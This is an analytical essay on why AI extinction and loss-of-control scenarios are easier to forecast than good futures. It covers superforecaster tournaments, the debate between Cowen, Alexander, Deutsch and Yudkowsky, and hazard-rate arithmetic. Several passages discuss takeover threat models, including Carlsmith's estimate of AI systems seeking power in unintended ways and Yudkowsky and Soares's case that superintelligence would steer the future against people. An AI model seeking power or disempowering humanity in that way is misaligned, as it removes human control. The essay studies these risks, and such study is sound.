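# Why catastrophic AI scenarios are easier to forecast than good ones, and what that biases

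## What is an absorbing outcome, and what does "easier to forecast" mean?

Predictions about artificial intelligence (AI) range from human extinction to long, healthy and prosperous lives. Extinction is easy to describe and impossible to reverse. A good future has many parts, people disagree about which of them matter, and a society that reaches a good future can lose it again. These differences may affect how much people study each kind of outcome, how probable they think it is, and how much governments do about it. Some of that effect may be justified, since an irreversible loss is a fair reason for extra care.

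Consider two questions about the year 2100. Will AI have killed everyone? Will AI have made human life much better?

A forecaster can start on the extinction question almost at once, because everyone who hears it knows roughly what it means. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 80 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 89 experts. Participants estimated the probability that AI would "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000" by a given year, according to an account Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute. That wording defines how few survivors count as extinction, but not what counts as AI causing it. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey of a newer panel, reports that some forecasters could hardly imagine a disaster that didn't involve AI, because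 they thought it was becoming part of every route to catastrophe.

To forecast whether AI will make life "much better", a forecaster has to specify for whom, in what respect, and compared with what. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about benefits in separate questions in the summer of 2026, and the forecasts showed a large gain in lifespan but little in life satisfaction. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected US life expectancy, now 79, to reach 95 in 2100 if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. Six of the sixteen extra years expected under rapid progress therefore arrive in either case, and a forecaster has to decide whether to credit AI for them. Global life satisfaction, which people rate on a ladder from 0 to 10, was 5.44 in 2025, and most median forecasts put it at only 5.5 to 5.6 by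 2040, however fast AI advances. The lifespan and satisfaction forecasts don't contradict each other, because they cover different populations and dates.

Asking a looser question, such as whether AI's effect will be positive overall, hides the problem without solving it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) found that in spring 2026, 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, but 68.4% expected it to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. If the same experts answered both questions, at least a quarter of them held both views, and "positive overall" doesn't show how they weighed one effect against the other. Some people would reject certain trade-offs altogether. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), for example, does not count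 a future controlled by AI or by a small unelected group as a good one, even if everybody is materially well off.

A *good outcome* is a future in which AI has made life much better by a stated measure, since without a measure there is nothing to forecast.

### Outcomes that nobody can leave

Picture a gambler in a casino that gives no credit. While the money lasts, the gambler's holdings go up and down, and a bad evening can follow a good one. At zero the gambler cannot place another bet, and so stays at zero. Mathematicians call this an absorbing state. If *X*<sub>t</sub> is the state of the game after *t* bets, a state *a* is absorbing when

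P(*X*<sub>t+1</sub> = *a* | *X*<sub>t</sub> = *a*) = 1,

that is, when a player who is in *a* now is certain to be in *a* after the next step. Being rich has no such property. As long as play goes on, a large pile of chips is only a place the gambler happens to be.

An *absorbing outcome* is a state of the world that, once entered, is never left. Human extinction is the clearest case. The philosopher Hilary Greaves adds two small qualifications in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023). First, humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so the concern is premature extinction. Second, "never" has to mean never in practice, because a quantum fluctuation could in principle put humanity back together atom by atom.

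Forecasters' thresholds do not always mark an absorbing outcome. A population reduced to 4,000 people would count as extinct under the 2022 tournament's question but might still rebuild. The institute's 2026 panel answered a question about a catastrophe that kills over 10% of the world's population within five years, and survivors could recover from that too.

Loss of human control over AI is the difficult case because the phrase covers some outcomes that would be absorbing and others that plainly would not. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found that some existing definitions require only a loss of reliable direction or oversight, while others require that there be no clear path to regaining control. Some definitions include failures that occur in current systems. Apollo's own scheme has three grades: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control.

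Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define permanent disempowerment as the loss of both humanity's meaningful influence over the course of civilisation and every realistic means of regaining it. This could happen even while people remain numerous and prosperous. They also warn that neither a failure to recover by a particular date nor a low estimated chance of recovery proves that recovery will never come, which matters for anyone writing a forecast question.

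In a borderline example from Greaves, a totalitarian regime takes over the world with technology that will very probably keep it in power until humans die out, but it has about a 1% chance of being overthrown. By the strict definition, this outcome is not absorbing. Greaves still counts it as an existential catastrophe because the takeover shifts so much probability from much better futures to much worse ones. That seems right, so a near-absorbing outcome can deserve the same concern as an absorbing one.

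*Catastrophe* here means human extinction or a permanent, near-total loss of human control or prospects, except where a source sets its own threshold, as the 10% question does. This is close to two definitions that Greaves quotes from other philosophers. Nick Bostrom's covers premature extinction and the permanent, drastic destruction of the potential for "desirable future development"; Toby Ord's is "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Words like "desirable" and "potential" are about as open to interpretation as "better". Jhrosenberg, who worked on the Forecasting Research Institute's attempt to turn Ord's idea into a question with a definite answer, writes that the team struggled to find satisfactory criteria for an "unrecoverable dystopia" and especially for the destruction of long-term potential. So the one-sentence simplicity applies mainly to extinction, not to bad outcomes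 in general.

Most good outcomes can be lost. Life expectancy can fall, growth can stop, and a free country can become a dictatorship. Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt coined the term "existential eucatastrophe" for the opposite of an existential catastrophe. Greaves defines it as an event that raises the expected value of humanity's future by at least about as much as that future was already worth. Successful space settlement or "friendly" advanced AI might qualify. But under her definition, a later catastrophe could still wipe out the gain. The exception would be a good outcome that included lasting protection, with the yearly chance of catastrophe staying close to zero. Writers on the subject call this existential security, and it is the nearest a civilisation could come to making its gains permanent.

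### Three meanings of "easier to forecast"

The claim that catastrophes are easier to forecast can mean that they are easier to describe, put a number on, or check afterwards. People switch between these meanings, and the claim is much stronger in one sense than in the other two.

*Ease of description* is how little a speaker has to specify before a listener knows what they are predicting. Extinction is very easy to describe, permanent loss of control is harder, and "AI makes life much better" is the hardest until somebody names a measure.

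To estimate the probability of an outcome, forecasters usually start from a reference class, a set of similar past events whose frequency gives a first estimate. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* points out that existential risk from AI has no such class. It treats the usefulness of past experience as a matter of degree. Past experience is a very good guide to coin tosses. For car accidents, the choice of data might shift an estimate by 20% or so, which is good enough for an insurer. For geopolitical events, it is already unclear which past events belong in the class, and for an AI catastrophe it is even less clear.

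People's estimates are correspondingly unstable. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Their answers differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the researchers asked the question. Graduates who first saw example odds for other low-probability events gave much lower figures. These were members of the public, and experts' estimates may well be more stable. But evidently people can have almost no idea how large the answer is even when the question is clear.

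Several parts of a good future are easier on this score. US life expectancy rose about 13 years between 1946 and 2023, so a forecaster has a trend to extend or to argue with. Life satisfaction has hardly moved in more than a decade, and the institute's forecasters often gave that as their reason for expecting it to stay put. (A trend is a poor guide if AI turns out to break trends, so a confident number may still be a bad one.)

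Forecasts of absorbing outcomes are also hard to check. If everyone is dead, nobody is left to score the forecast. A permanent takeover has survivors, but Greaves notes that somebody judging it shortly afterwards could not know for certain that it was permanent. The wait is equally long for good and bad questions about 2100, and Hadshar says it will be many decades before anyone knows which of the tournament's extinction forecasts were more accurate. After that wait, though, a forecast of life expectancy in 2100 can be scored against a published statistic.

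Extinction is therefore easy to forecast in the first sense and hard in the other two. Good outcomes are nearly the opposite, because the hard part is choosing a good measure, and forecasting that measure is then comparatively ordinary.

### Forecasts and scenarios

A *forecast* is a probability for a stated event by a stated date. A *scenario* is a detailed story of one possible future, and it may have no probability attached. Climate science has long distinguished between the two. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, describes scenarios as "alternative images without ascribed likelihoods", whereas forecasts indicate the outcomes their makers consider most likely.

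Detail makes a scenario easier to picture and also less likely to come true as told, because every added step is one more thing that has to happen. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of the danger from power-seeking AI, which Hadshar sets beside the tournament results, shows the arithmetic. Carlsmith gave

- 65% to its becoming possible and affordable, by 2070, to build AI systems of the relevant kind, which can plan and act strategically;
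- 80% to strong incentives to build and deploy them, if so;
- 40%, given both, to its being much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy;
- 65%, given all of that, to some deployed systems seeking power with very damaging results, on the order of a trillion dollars.

The product, 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65, is about 14%, even though no single step looks far-fetched and the least likely has a probability of 40%. Carlsmith puts the worse outcome, which Hadshar lists beside the extinction forecasts, at 5%. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise point out that evidence for one step of a pathway does not automatically support the rest.

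An outcome can be much more probable than any one story that leads to it, because its probability is the sum over all the separate ways of reaching it. Suppose a hundred different stories end in catastrophe, no two of them can both happen, and each has a probability of 0.1%. Catastrophe then has a probability of 10%, even though each story is very unlikely. According to the essay *musings on scenario forecasting and ai*, much of the deadlock between people who fear AI and people who do not comes from judging the outcome by individual stories. One side imagines specific bad scenarios and the other specific good ones, and each easily refutes the other's. The essay suggests asking instead what share of all possible scenarios turn out well, but that question is harder to reason about and takes longer to explain.

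### What might be biased

If ease of description does distort people's thinking, it could affect how much analysis an outcome gets, how probable people think it is, and how much policy attention it draws. Any one of these can be distorted without the others. For example, Sienicki and Sienicki devote some eighty pages to how AI might eliminate humanity but decline to estimate the probability of extinction, so even if that is too much analysis, it cannot have inflated an estimate of theirs.

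In the 2022 tournament, too, superforecasters gave the highest priority to a risk they didn't consider the most likely. The median superforecaster gave a 4% chance to a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 and 2.13% to an AI one (in both cases, more than 10% of humanity dying within five years). Yet when the organisers asked how to divide extra money or researchers among the risks, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters put nuclear risk first only once, in a survey after the tournament that asked them to divide $50 billion in an imaginary world where nobody was yet spending anything. Hadshar suggests they otherwise favoured AI because they thought it was underfunded given what others already spend. A critic who saw only the allocations might have wrongly inferred that they had an exaggerated fear of AI.

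Survey questions about "concern" mix severity with likelihood. In one survey of AI researchers, 86% of those who answered thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. Grace and colleagues, who ran the survey, point out that a respondent might mean a scenario would be especially disastrous, especially likely, or both, and that the data don't distinguish between these.

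Each suspected bias also needs its own kind of evidence. We can show that probabilities are off by comparing them with outcomes, or at least by finding that answers shift with wording when they should not. To show that analysis is lopsided, we have to ask what more study of the neglected outcomes would have found. Policy attention depends on values and on what governments can change, as well as on probability. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives one reason to treat the worst outcomes differently even at equal odds: after an existential catastrophe, humanity cannot learn from the mistake and build better safeguards. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* favors safety restrictions that address specific, measurable risks over broad ones based on hypothetical risks, and two people could disagree about that even if they agreed on every probability.

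## Why is a catastrophe easier to describe than a good future?

Whether ease of description biases anyone depends partly on why catastrophe is easier to describe. If the reason is the limits of human imagination or the way people argue, the ease is not evidence about what will happen, and a forecaster should discount it. But some writers think catastrophe is easy to forecast because it is the likely result, and if they are right, a forecaster should not discount that ease.

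### Destroying is easier than creating

The economist Tyler Cowen argues in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), an essay on the blog Marginal Revolution, that long discussion of the future makes people more pessimistic. His premise is that destroying is easier than creating. People who think about the future from a blank slate try to see how everything in it would fit together, and this gets harder the longer they talk. Destruction needs no such explanation, and Cowen sums up the case for it in one word, "boom!" Long discussion, he says, also gives people an "illusion of predictability".

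Cowen's other main premise is that nobody can foresee what a radical technology will do in the medium run, let alone the long run. Cowen's example is the printing press, which made possible the scientific and industrial revolutions but also the spread of Lenin's and Hitler's writings. Nobody at the start had any real idea what was coming. So Cowen recommends "radical agnosticism", which means treating every specific scenario as unlikely, including extinction, and not debating the pessimists on their own terms. Cowen's practical advice is to "take the plunge" with AI, while supporting work on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend, some of which Cowen has funded.

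The diagnosis is plausible, within limits. Cowen appeals to an "inner Hayekian", after Friedrich Hayek, the economist who argued that much of social order arises without a designer. Nobody in 1440 could have explained how a city of ten million people would feed itself, but such cities now exist. If we can't see how a society with very advanced AI would work, that is only weak evidence that it won't.

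The premise about destruction can mean two things. One is that destroying something is physically easier than making it, as with a vase, regardless of how people describe it. If that is true, destruction really is more likely, other things being equal, and somebody who grows gloomier after thinking about it has learned something. A good future may also need many things to go right at once, which again affects the odds. The other meaning is that stories of destruction are easier to tell than their probability warrants. Cowen's argument depends on this second claim, but he moves from one claim to the other within a sentence.

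Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, attacks Cowen's conclusion in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to assume that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. If astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long heading for Earth, we would have no idea what was going to happen, and few people would find that reassuring. Alexander considers three ways to defend Cowen's inference and rejects them all.

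One way to defend Cowen's position is to estimate the risk of extinction from a reference class, but the estimate depends on the class chosen. None of the hundred or so major inventions since agriculture killed humanity, which puts the rate close to zero. One can just as well say that about a dozen times a species of early human gave rise to a more intelligent one that then wiped it out, which puts the rate close to 100%. The palaeontology is loose, but choosing between the comparisons still requires an argument, which Cowen doesn't give.

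Another way to rescue the argument is to count possible futures, but this works only if they are equally specific and equally likely. If humanity dies in one of a hundred futures, counting puts the risk at 1%. Alexander replies that anyone could then lower that figure by thinking up more futures, such as ones where aliens come as missionaries or only want to buy uranium.

The third rescue is a rule that anything unproven has a probability of zero. Alexander compares this to doctors saying early in the coronavirus pandemic that there was no evidence the virus spread between people, when nobody had studied whether it did.

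Alexander's rule is that someone with no idea whether a statement is true should give it a 50% chance, and that anyone who gives a different number should make a specific case for it. The rule is less neutral than it looks, because "AI will kill everyone", "AI will change very little" and "AI will make everyone rich" can't each have a 50% chance when no two of them can be true together. So ignorance alone doesn't justify a number in either direction. Alexander's estimate at the time, a 33% chance that AI will cause extinction, came from thinking about the question a lot, which Cowen distrusts.

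Cowen's advice to go ahead rests on more than ignorance. Cowen anticipates the reply that nobody would board a plane with radically uncertain chances of landing, and answers that the long period of slow change is ending anyway, so staying on the ground isn't an option. That could be a good argument even if the risk were high. But Alexander's charge does apply to Cowen's expectation that the good will "considerably outweigh the bad", because by the essay's own premise nobody can make a long-run forecast like that.

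Zvi Mowshowitz, another writer on AI, objects that worried people do not reason as Cowen supposes. Mowshowitz almost never hears anyone argue that destruction is probable because it is simple. The usual argument is that the world suits humans because human intelligence has shaped it, and that once something more intelligent shapes it, the world will suit that instead. Mowshowitz also argues that if we truly knew nothing about what advanced AIs would want, we should consider everything they might want, and few of the resulting futures would contain much that people value. Good futures would then be the specific, improbable scenarios, and doom would cover all the others.

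Mowshowitz also thinks some broad long-range forecasts are possible. Someone watching early humans master fire might have guessed that they would dominate the Earth, without knowing the details. This example relies on hindsight, but Mowshowitz sees a similar guess in the myth of Prometheus, where the gods forbid humans fire because they fear losing their own place.

### Knowledge that nobody has yet

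The physicist David Deutsch attributes forecasters' pessimism to what they cannot know. In *Against Bayesianism*, an interview with Joe Walker, he argues that a civilisation's future depends on knowledge its members have yet to create, and that nobody can predict that knowledge because predicting it would mean already having it. Someone forecasting energy production in 1900 would have left out nuclear power, because scientists had only just discovered radioactivity and did not know it could supply energy.

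We can see today's problems, but many of their solutions depend on knowledge that doesn't exist yet. A forecast from present knowledge will therefore include the problems and leave out those solutions, which biases it toward pessimism. Deutsch illustrates how blind even experts can be with the physicist Albert Michelson, who in 1894 thought there was hardly any chance that the basic laws of physics would ever be replaced. Quantum theory and relativity arrived within about a decade.

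But future knowledge can also bring new problems, which are as hard to foresee as its benefits. Nobody in 1900 could foresee nuclear power or, for the same reason, nuclear weapons. Deutsch adds that someone in 1900 who had magically learned about nuclear power might have wrongly predicted that there would be no global warming, because they could not also foresee an environmental movement that opposed nuclear energy.

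This ignorance tilts forecasts toward pessimism only if knowledge solves more problems than it creates. Deutsch believes it does, and told Horgan in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch* that "All evils are due to lack of knowledge". In the interview with Walker, he says that other human species and earlier civilisations died out because they lacked a little more knowledge, about hygiene or irrigation for example, and that no civilisation ever perished from too much science. That is true, but nearly all of those societies had no means of destroying everyone, so their history is weak evidence about the dangers of knowledge that provides such means.

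The history of prediction is also a problem for Deutsch's argument. In the same interview, Deutsch says that people in the 19th century were optimistic and tended to overestimate progress, and that a rigid pessimism set in during the 20th. But the Victorians were just as ignorant of future discoveries as anybody since, so if that ignorance were enough to make forecasts gloomy, theirs should have been gloomy. Deutsch blames the later pessimism on mistaken ideas in universities and government, and Walker suggests the slowdown in economic growth after about 1972. On either account, the pessimism is specific to its period, and forecasts in another period might be optimistic.

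Forecasters who know that their estimates leave out future solutions can correct for this by setting aside some probability for a fix that nobody has thought of yet. That seems to leave no known bias in the probabilities. But a scenario may still come out too gloomy, even when its author's probabilities are sound, because nobody can write a scene about a discovery that hasn't happened.

Deutsch would not accept the correction, because he denies that most such events have probabilities at all. Astronomers can calculate the chance that a rock from the asteroid belt will hit Earth because they have a good explanation of how it moves. Deutsch considers Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe within a century to be prophecy, because no such explanation supports it. Someone who thinks they have a good explanation of why AI would be catastrophic could therefore still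 defend a forecast on Deutsch's terms.

### Agreement about evils, and happiness by contrast

Deutsch takes much of this outlook from the philosopher Karl Popper, who had a different reason for thinking that evils are easier to discuss. In *Utopia and Violence*, a 1947 lecture, Popper argues that people can agree on the worst evils of their society much more easily than on an ideal one. The evils are "with us here and now", so people who suffer from poverty, war or disease can describe them to people who don't, and the listeners can check what they hear. But we know ideals "only from our dreams" and from those of poets and prophets, and no scientific method can choose between them. Popper feared that anyone set on a blueprint for the ideal society would end up using force against people with a different one, so he advised governments to remove particular miseries and leave happiness to private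 effort.

However, extinction is not with us here and now, and nobody has lived through it, so by Popper's test it belongs with the dreams. The test therefore explains agreement about evils like unemployment much better than it explains agreement about extinction. People with conflicting ideals can agree that extinction is bad without settling whose ideal is best, because nearly all of them would lose what they care about if everybody died.

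George Orwell, writing as John Freeman in the left-wing weekly *Tribune* in December 1943, suggested that people cannot describe happiness "except in terms of contrast". The Cratchit family in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol* are convincingly happy because for once they have enough to eat. Medieval songs celebrated spring because it brought milk and fresh meat after months of salt pork. When an author makes happiness permanent, the contrast disappears and the happiness is no longer convincing.

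Orwell calls Heaven "as great a flop as Utopia", whereas writers have often described Hell in convincing detail. Jonathan Swift savaged human society in *Gulliver's Travels*, but the wise horses he admired come across as dreary. Orwell compares the inventors of utopias to a man with toothache who thinks that happiness consists in not having toothache. H. G. Wells's future worlds have no war, poverty, dirt, disease or overwork. Orwell grants that everyone wants to be rid of these things, but doubts that anyone wants to live in the result.

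All of Orwell's evidence concerns whether a picture of the future attracts anyone, but a prediction can be clear without being attractive. "US life expectancy will be 95" is clear but doesn't excite most readers. So Orwell explains why good futures are hard to make vivid, but only partly why they are hard to specify. He touches on specification, the harder problem, only once, when he writes in the middle of the war that the world wants peace but "cannot accurately define" it because it has never had any.

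The toothache example also suggests that extinction is easy to describe because it is an absence. "No more people" takes three words, but so does "no more malaria", which is just as easy to understand and which nearly everyone would welcome. Popper's recommended aims are mostly absences too, and they would make good forecast questions. Some good outcomes are therefore as simple to describe as bad ones. But a single absence is enough for the worst outcome, while a whole list of them still doesn't describe a life anyone wants, which was Orwell's complaint about Wells.

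### What is wrong with described utopias

In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, reports gathering visions of utopia from existing writing, adding some new ones, and asking several hundred people to rate the most appealing. None averaged as high as 4 on a 5-point scale. In the highest-rated vision, which stressed freedom, people may do anything that doesn't interfere with someone else's life, and technology has made everyone rich enough to afford what they want. Karnofsky had not expected it to win, because the respondents were overwhelmingly on the political left. A vision centred on government was rated very poorly.

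Karnofsky thinks that detailed utopias tend to sound dull, homogeneous and alien. They sound dull because they leave out conflict, which much of what people enjoy depends on, including most jokes. They sound homogeneous because it is hard to describe many different ways of living at once, and any single way appeals to only a few people. They sound alien because people value many things about their present lives that they couldn't list, so an unfamiliar world always seems to lack something.

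The novel *Walden Two* illustrates this. Its characters work four hours a day, have plenty of food, and spend their free time on music, chess and tennis. Karnofsky admits that nearly every sentence in a summary of the novel sounds like an improvement on life today, but he still imagines fake smiles and people playing tennis half-heartedly while wondering what it is all for. A more abstract utopia that promises only freedom and choice avoids these reactions, but people can't picture it and it doesn't move them much.

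The survey is weak evidence of an asymmetry because Karnofsky selected or wrote the descriptions and didn't ask people to rate bad futures for comparison. A low score is also poor evidence of how good the described world would be. Karnofsky points out that a description of today's world would probably have sounded like a horrible dystopia to most people a thousand years ago, even though life is probably much better now. Karnofsky therefore thinks the problem lies in how the futures are described, and proposes a remedy.

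Joseph Carlsmith, whose estimate of the danger from power-seeking AI came up earlier, has nearly the opposite worry, that concrete utopias are too small. He calls utopias concrete when they describe life in specific, human-scale terms, and sublime when they emphasise how far the best futures lie beyond our understanding. One concrete utopia is a friend's hope of sitting on a giant pile of pizza and playing video games all day. Carlsmith borrows an image from Nick Bostrom, in which apes debate whether to evolve into humans and list a lot of bananas as an advantage. The apes would get the bananas, but their list leaves out nearly everything that matters about being human.

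A sublime utopia avoids that mistake but risks having no content. Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia*, which Carlsmith considers the best attempt, starts with the best moments in an ordinary life and asks the reader to imagine going much further in the same direction. That may give people a sense of what is at stake, but it doesn't give a forecaster anything to score.

If Karnofsky and Carlsmith are both right, a picture of the far future that is familiar enough to attract people is probably wrong, and one strange enough to be right will probably put them off. Vague bad futures, such as the "unrecoverable dystopia", partly share this problem. Carlsmith remarks that Hell as distance from God is much less frightening than Hell as torture. Extinction doesn't have this problem because it leaves no way of life to describe.

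### Predicting the end without the path

The explanations so far attribute this ease to the person doing the describing. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want governments to halt work on superintelligence (AI far smarter than any human), think the difference lies in the world itself. *Are you just pessimistic?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers a reader who has heard both hopeful and frightening stories and concludes that the risk is moderate.

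Yudkowsky and Soares reply that stories are not marbles to weigh on a scale. Suppose somebody predicts that in two hundred years there will be exactly eight whales, all of them purple. One could fill a book with stories that end that way and another with stories that don't, and the prediction would still not be a toss-up. It is so narrow that it won't come true unless the main forces steering the world are aiming at it. They think the same of a good outcome from superintelligence, and their argument has four steps:

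- Researchers are trying to build AIs far smarter than any human, and will probably succeed at some point.
- Such AIs will steer the future.
- Current methods give people very little ability to choose what the AIs steer toward.
- There are many directions in which the AIs could steer, and most of them are not good for people.

On this view, a catastrophe is probable however the details turn out. The idea goes back to Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence*, in which a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict a single turn, but he can confidently predict that the car will reach the airport. Likewise, he can't guess the moves of Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, but he can predict that Kasparov will win. If AI is like this, it doesn't help Cowen's case that every specific scenario is unlikely, because the car reaches the airport even though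 every particular sequence of turns is unlikely too.

But Yudkowsky writes in the Read the Sequences copy of the essay that the chess prediction works "because I know, and understand, Kasparov's goals". Nobody knows the goals of a future superintelligence, and the third step of the argument depends on people being unable to choose them. So Yudkowsky and Soares are predicting where the car will not go. That can be a sound bet, because if a driver picked a destination at random from a whole country, the airport would be very unlikely.

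AI developers are trying to determine the outcome, though, and the purple-whale argument doesn't apply to outcomes that the main forces in the world are aiming at. The chance of a good future then depends almost entirely on how well the developers' methods work and how exactly an AI's goals have to match human ones before people can live well. A good future may be as narrow a target as eight purple whales by a strict standard, or more like "some whales" by a looser one.

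Chess also has fixed rules, and nobody discovers a new kind of piece halfway through a game. With AI, Deutsch's point about unforeseeable knowledge could apply, since people may find ways to control it that no one can describe today. But a much smarter AI would also make discoveries, probably faster than people would.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider extinction far more likely than any outcome in which AI keeps people alive. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they add that the title of their book does not express complete certainty.

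### How to tell the explanations apart

Extinction would be easy to describe however unlikely it was, so its likelihood can't explain why it is easy to describe. "An asteroid will destroy the Earth tomorrow," for example, is clear and almost certainly false. Yudkowsky and Soares offer a reason for assigning extinction a high probability. The disagreement is over whether high estimates come from arguments like theirs or from how easy the story is to tell, and there are several ways to investigate that.

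If people were pessimistic about AI because catastrophe is easy to describe, they should be pessimistic about every technology that could cause one. Yudkowsky and Soares say they are much more optimistic than the average person about nuclear power, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, and somewhat less worried than most about nuclear war. This counts in their favour, though it is self-reported. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* reviews Yudkowsky's old papers and posts and judges his track record to be poor. It suggests that some dramatic, confident belief about technology guided his work at every stage. Such a habit would be a reason to trust his estimate less, but it would not refute the argument, which someone with a better record could make just as well.

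Forecasts of the same endpoint from different causes are useful too. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament thought a nuclear catastrophe likelier than an AI one, though the same death toll defined both. Since the endpoint is equally easy to describe in both cases, something else must explain the gap. (Ease of description could still have raised both numbers.)

Researchers could test Cowen's claim that pessimism grows with discussion by asking people how likely a catastrophe is, having them discuss the danger for several hours, and asking again. If the only topic were AI, a rise in the estimates would be ambiguous, because people might have become more worried after hearing good arguments. The experiment also needs a topic where the danger is known to be small, such as asteroids from the asteroid belt. If estimates rose there too, the discussion itself would be the likely cause.

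Researchers could also vary how the good future is described while keeping the evidence the same. One group would estimate the chance of extinction alongside a vague "good future", and another alongside a good future with a specific measure and date. If the second group gave extinction a lower probability, ease of description would have been inflating the first group's estimate. An estimate based on the four steps should be about the same in both groups.

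The most direct test is how people respond to news about the third step. If researchers showed that they could reliably choose what a very capable AI aims at, extinction would be just as easy to describe, but the argument for expecting it would be much weaker. People who base their estimate on that argument should then lower it a great deal, and anyone who didn't would need another reason for it.

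## Does the arithmetic of absorbing outcomes tilt forecasts?

Even a forecaster who isn't swayed by stories may compare catastrophes and good outcomes unfairly, because people often word questions about the two differently. For example, in May, the chance that London will get some rain before 1 August is practically 100%, but the chance that it will be raining there at noon on 1 August is perhaps one in ten, even though the climate is the same.

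### "Ever by" and "true on"

An "ever by" question resolves yes if the event happens at any time before the stated date, while a "true on" question resolves yes only if the state holds on that date.

Moving the date later can raise an "ever by" probability or leave it where it was, but it can't lower it. Whatever has happened by 2050 has also happened by 2100, so

P(ever by 2100) = P(ever by 2050) + P(first happens between 2050 and 2100),

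and the added term can't be negative. A "true on" probability has another term, which pulls the other way:

P(true in 2100) = P(true in 2050) + P(false in 2050, true in 2100) − P(true in 2050, false in 2100).

If the world is likelier to lose the good outcome after 2050 than to gain it, the probability falls.

For an absorbing outcome the subtracted term is zero, because the outcome is never reversed. Humanity is extinct at the end of 2100 if and only if it died out at some time before then, so both wordings of the question have the same answer. The wording matters a great deal for a good outcome. Suppose, for illustration, that global life satisfaction, now about 5.4, has a 5% chance each year of rising above 6 and, once there, a 5% chance each year of dropping back. It then has a 98% chance of being above 6 at some time between 2027 and 2100, but only a 50% chance of being above 6 at the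 end of 2100.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked whether AI would cause extinction *by* a given year, but what life expectancy would be *in* 2100. Comparing such answers means counting extinction in any of the 74 years to 2100, but good conditions only in the last.

Part of this asymmetry is real, and a forecast should reflect it. If everyone dies in 2095, nobody is flourishing in 2100. But a "true on" question about 2100 doesn't count the fifty good years that may have come before, so a low probability doesn't mean the good outcome is unlikely to happen at some point.

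### A small yearly risk over 74 years

The hazard rate, the usual tool for adding up risk over time, is the chance per year (or month) of entering a state that has not yet been entered. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models how fast to develop AI, gives a simple example. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, so the probability of catastrophe within the year is 1 − e<sup>−0.12</sup>, or about 11%. This is slightly below 12% because a catastrophe can occur in a later month only if none occurred in the earlier ones.

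Now take a catastrophe with a hazard of 0.5% a year, from 2027 to 2100. (The number is invented.) To avoid it, humanity has to get through all 74 years, and the chance of that is 0.995<sup>74</sup>, about 69%. So the probability of catastrophe by 2100 is

1 − 0.995<sup>74</sup> ≈ 31%.

After a thousand years the cumulative probability is over 99%, and it keeps climbing toward 100%, as it would with any constant hazard above zero. The probability by 2100 is very sensitive to the yearly figure. It would be 7% at 0.1% a year and 52% at 1% a year, and I doubt many people could say from intuition which of those yearly figures they believe.

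Next, give humanity a way out. Each year it has a 2% chance of reaching existential security, which for now means a permanent state with no risk at all. A year in the dangerous period can then end in catastrophe (0.5%), in security (2%) or in another year of the same (97.5%). Adding up the chance of catastrophe over *n* years gives

0.005 / (0.005 + 0.02) × (1 − 0.975<sup>*n*</sup>).

For 74 years this is about 17%. As *n* grows, the last bracket approaches 1 and the probability rises towards a limit of 0.5/(0.5 + 2) = 20%. In the long run only the ratio of the two rates matters, and security comes before catastrophe four times out of five.

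Finally, if a secure humanity has a 1% chance each year of falling back into danger, catastrophe becomes the only permanent state, and its probability again tends to 100% over time. *Update an improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes* describes a model of this general kind, in which civilisation can pass through several later "times of perils".

| Assumption | Catastrophe by 2100 | Within 1,000 years | Eventually |
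|---|---|---|---|
| No safe state | 31% | 99% | 100% |
| Permanent security, 2% chance a year | 17% | 20% | 20% |
| The same, but with a 1% chance a year of losing it | 19% | 80% | 100% |

A forecast about 2100 depends a good deal on whether humanity can reach security, but hardly at all on whether it can later lose it. A forecast over a thousand years depends heavily on both.

In the version where security can be lost, the two wordings can also give very different probabilities for a good outcome. The chance that humanity reaches security at some time by 2100 is 68%, but the chance that it is secure at the end of 2100 is 51%. The second figure peaks at about 52% around 2122 and then falls toward zero, while the "ever by" figure keeps rising toward 80%.

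### When the yearly risk is uncertain or changes

The calculations so far assume that the hazard rate is known. A commenter on *Existential risk modelling with continuous time Markov* points out that a forecaster who ignores uncertainty about the rate will overestimate how fast risk compounds. If the hazard is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.9% a year, it averages 0.5%, but the probability of catastrophe within a thousand years is 82%, compared with over 99% for a known hazard of 0.5%. The longer the world survives, the more likely it is that the lower rate is the true one. *The discount rate is not zero* cites the economist Martin Weitzman for the general result that the lowest plausible rate dominates over long periods. If there is a 50% chance that the hazard is zero, the probability of catastrophe never rises above 50%, even if the model has no safe state.

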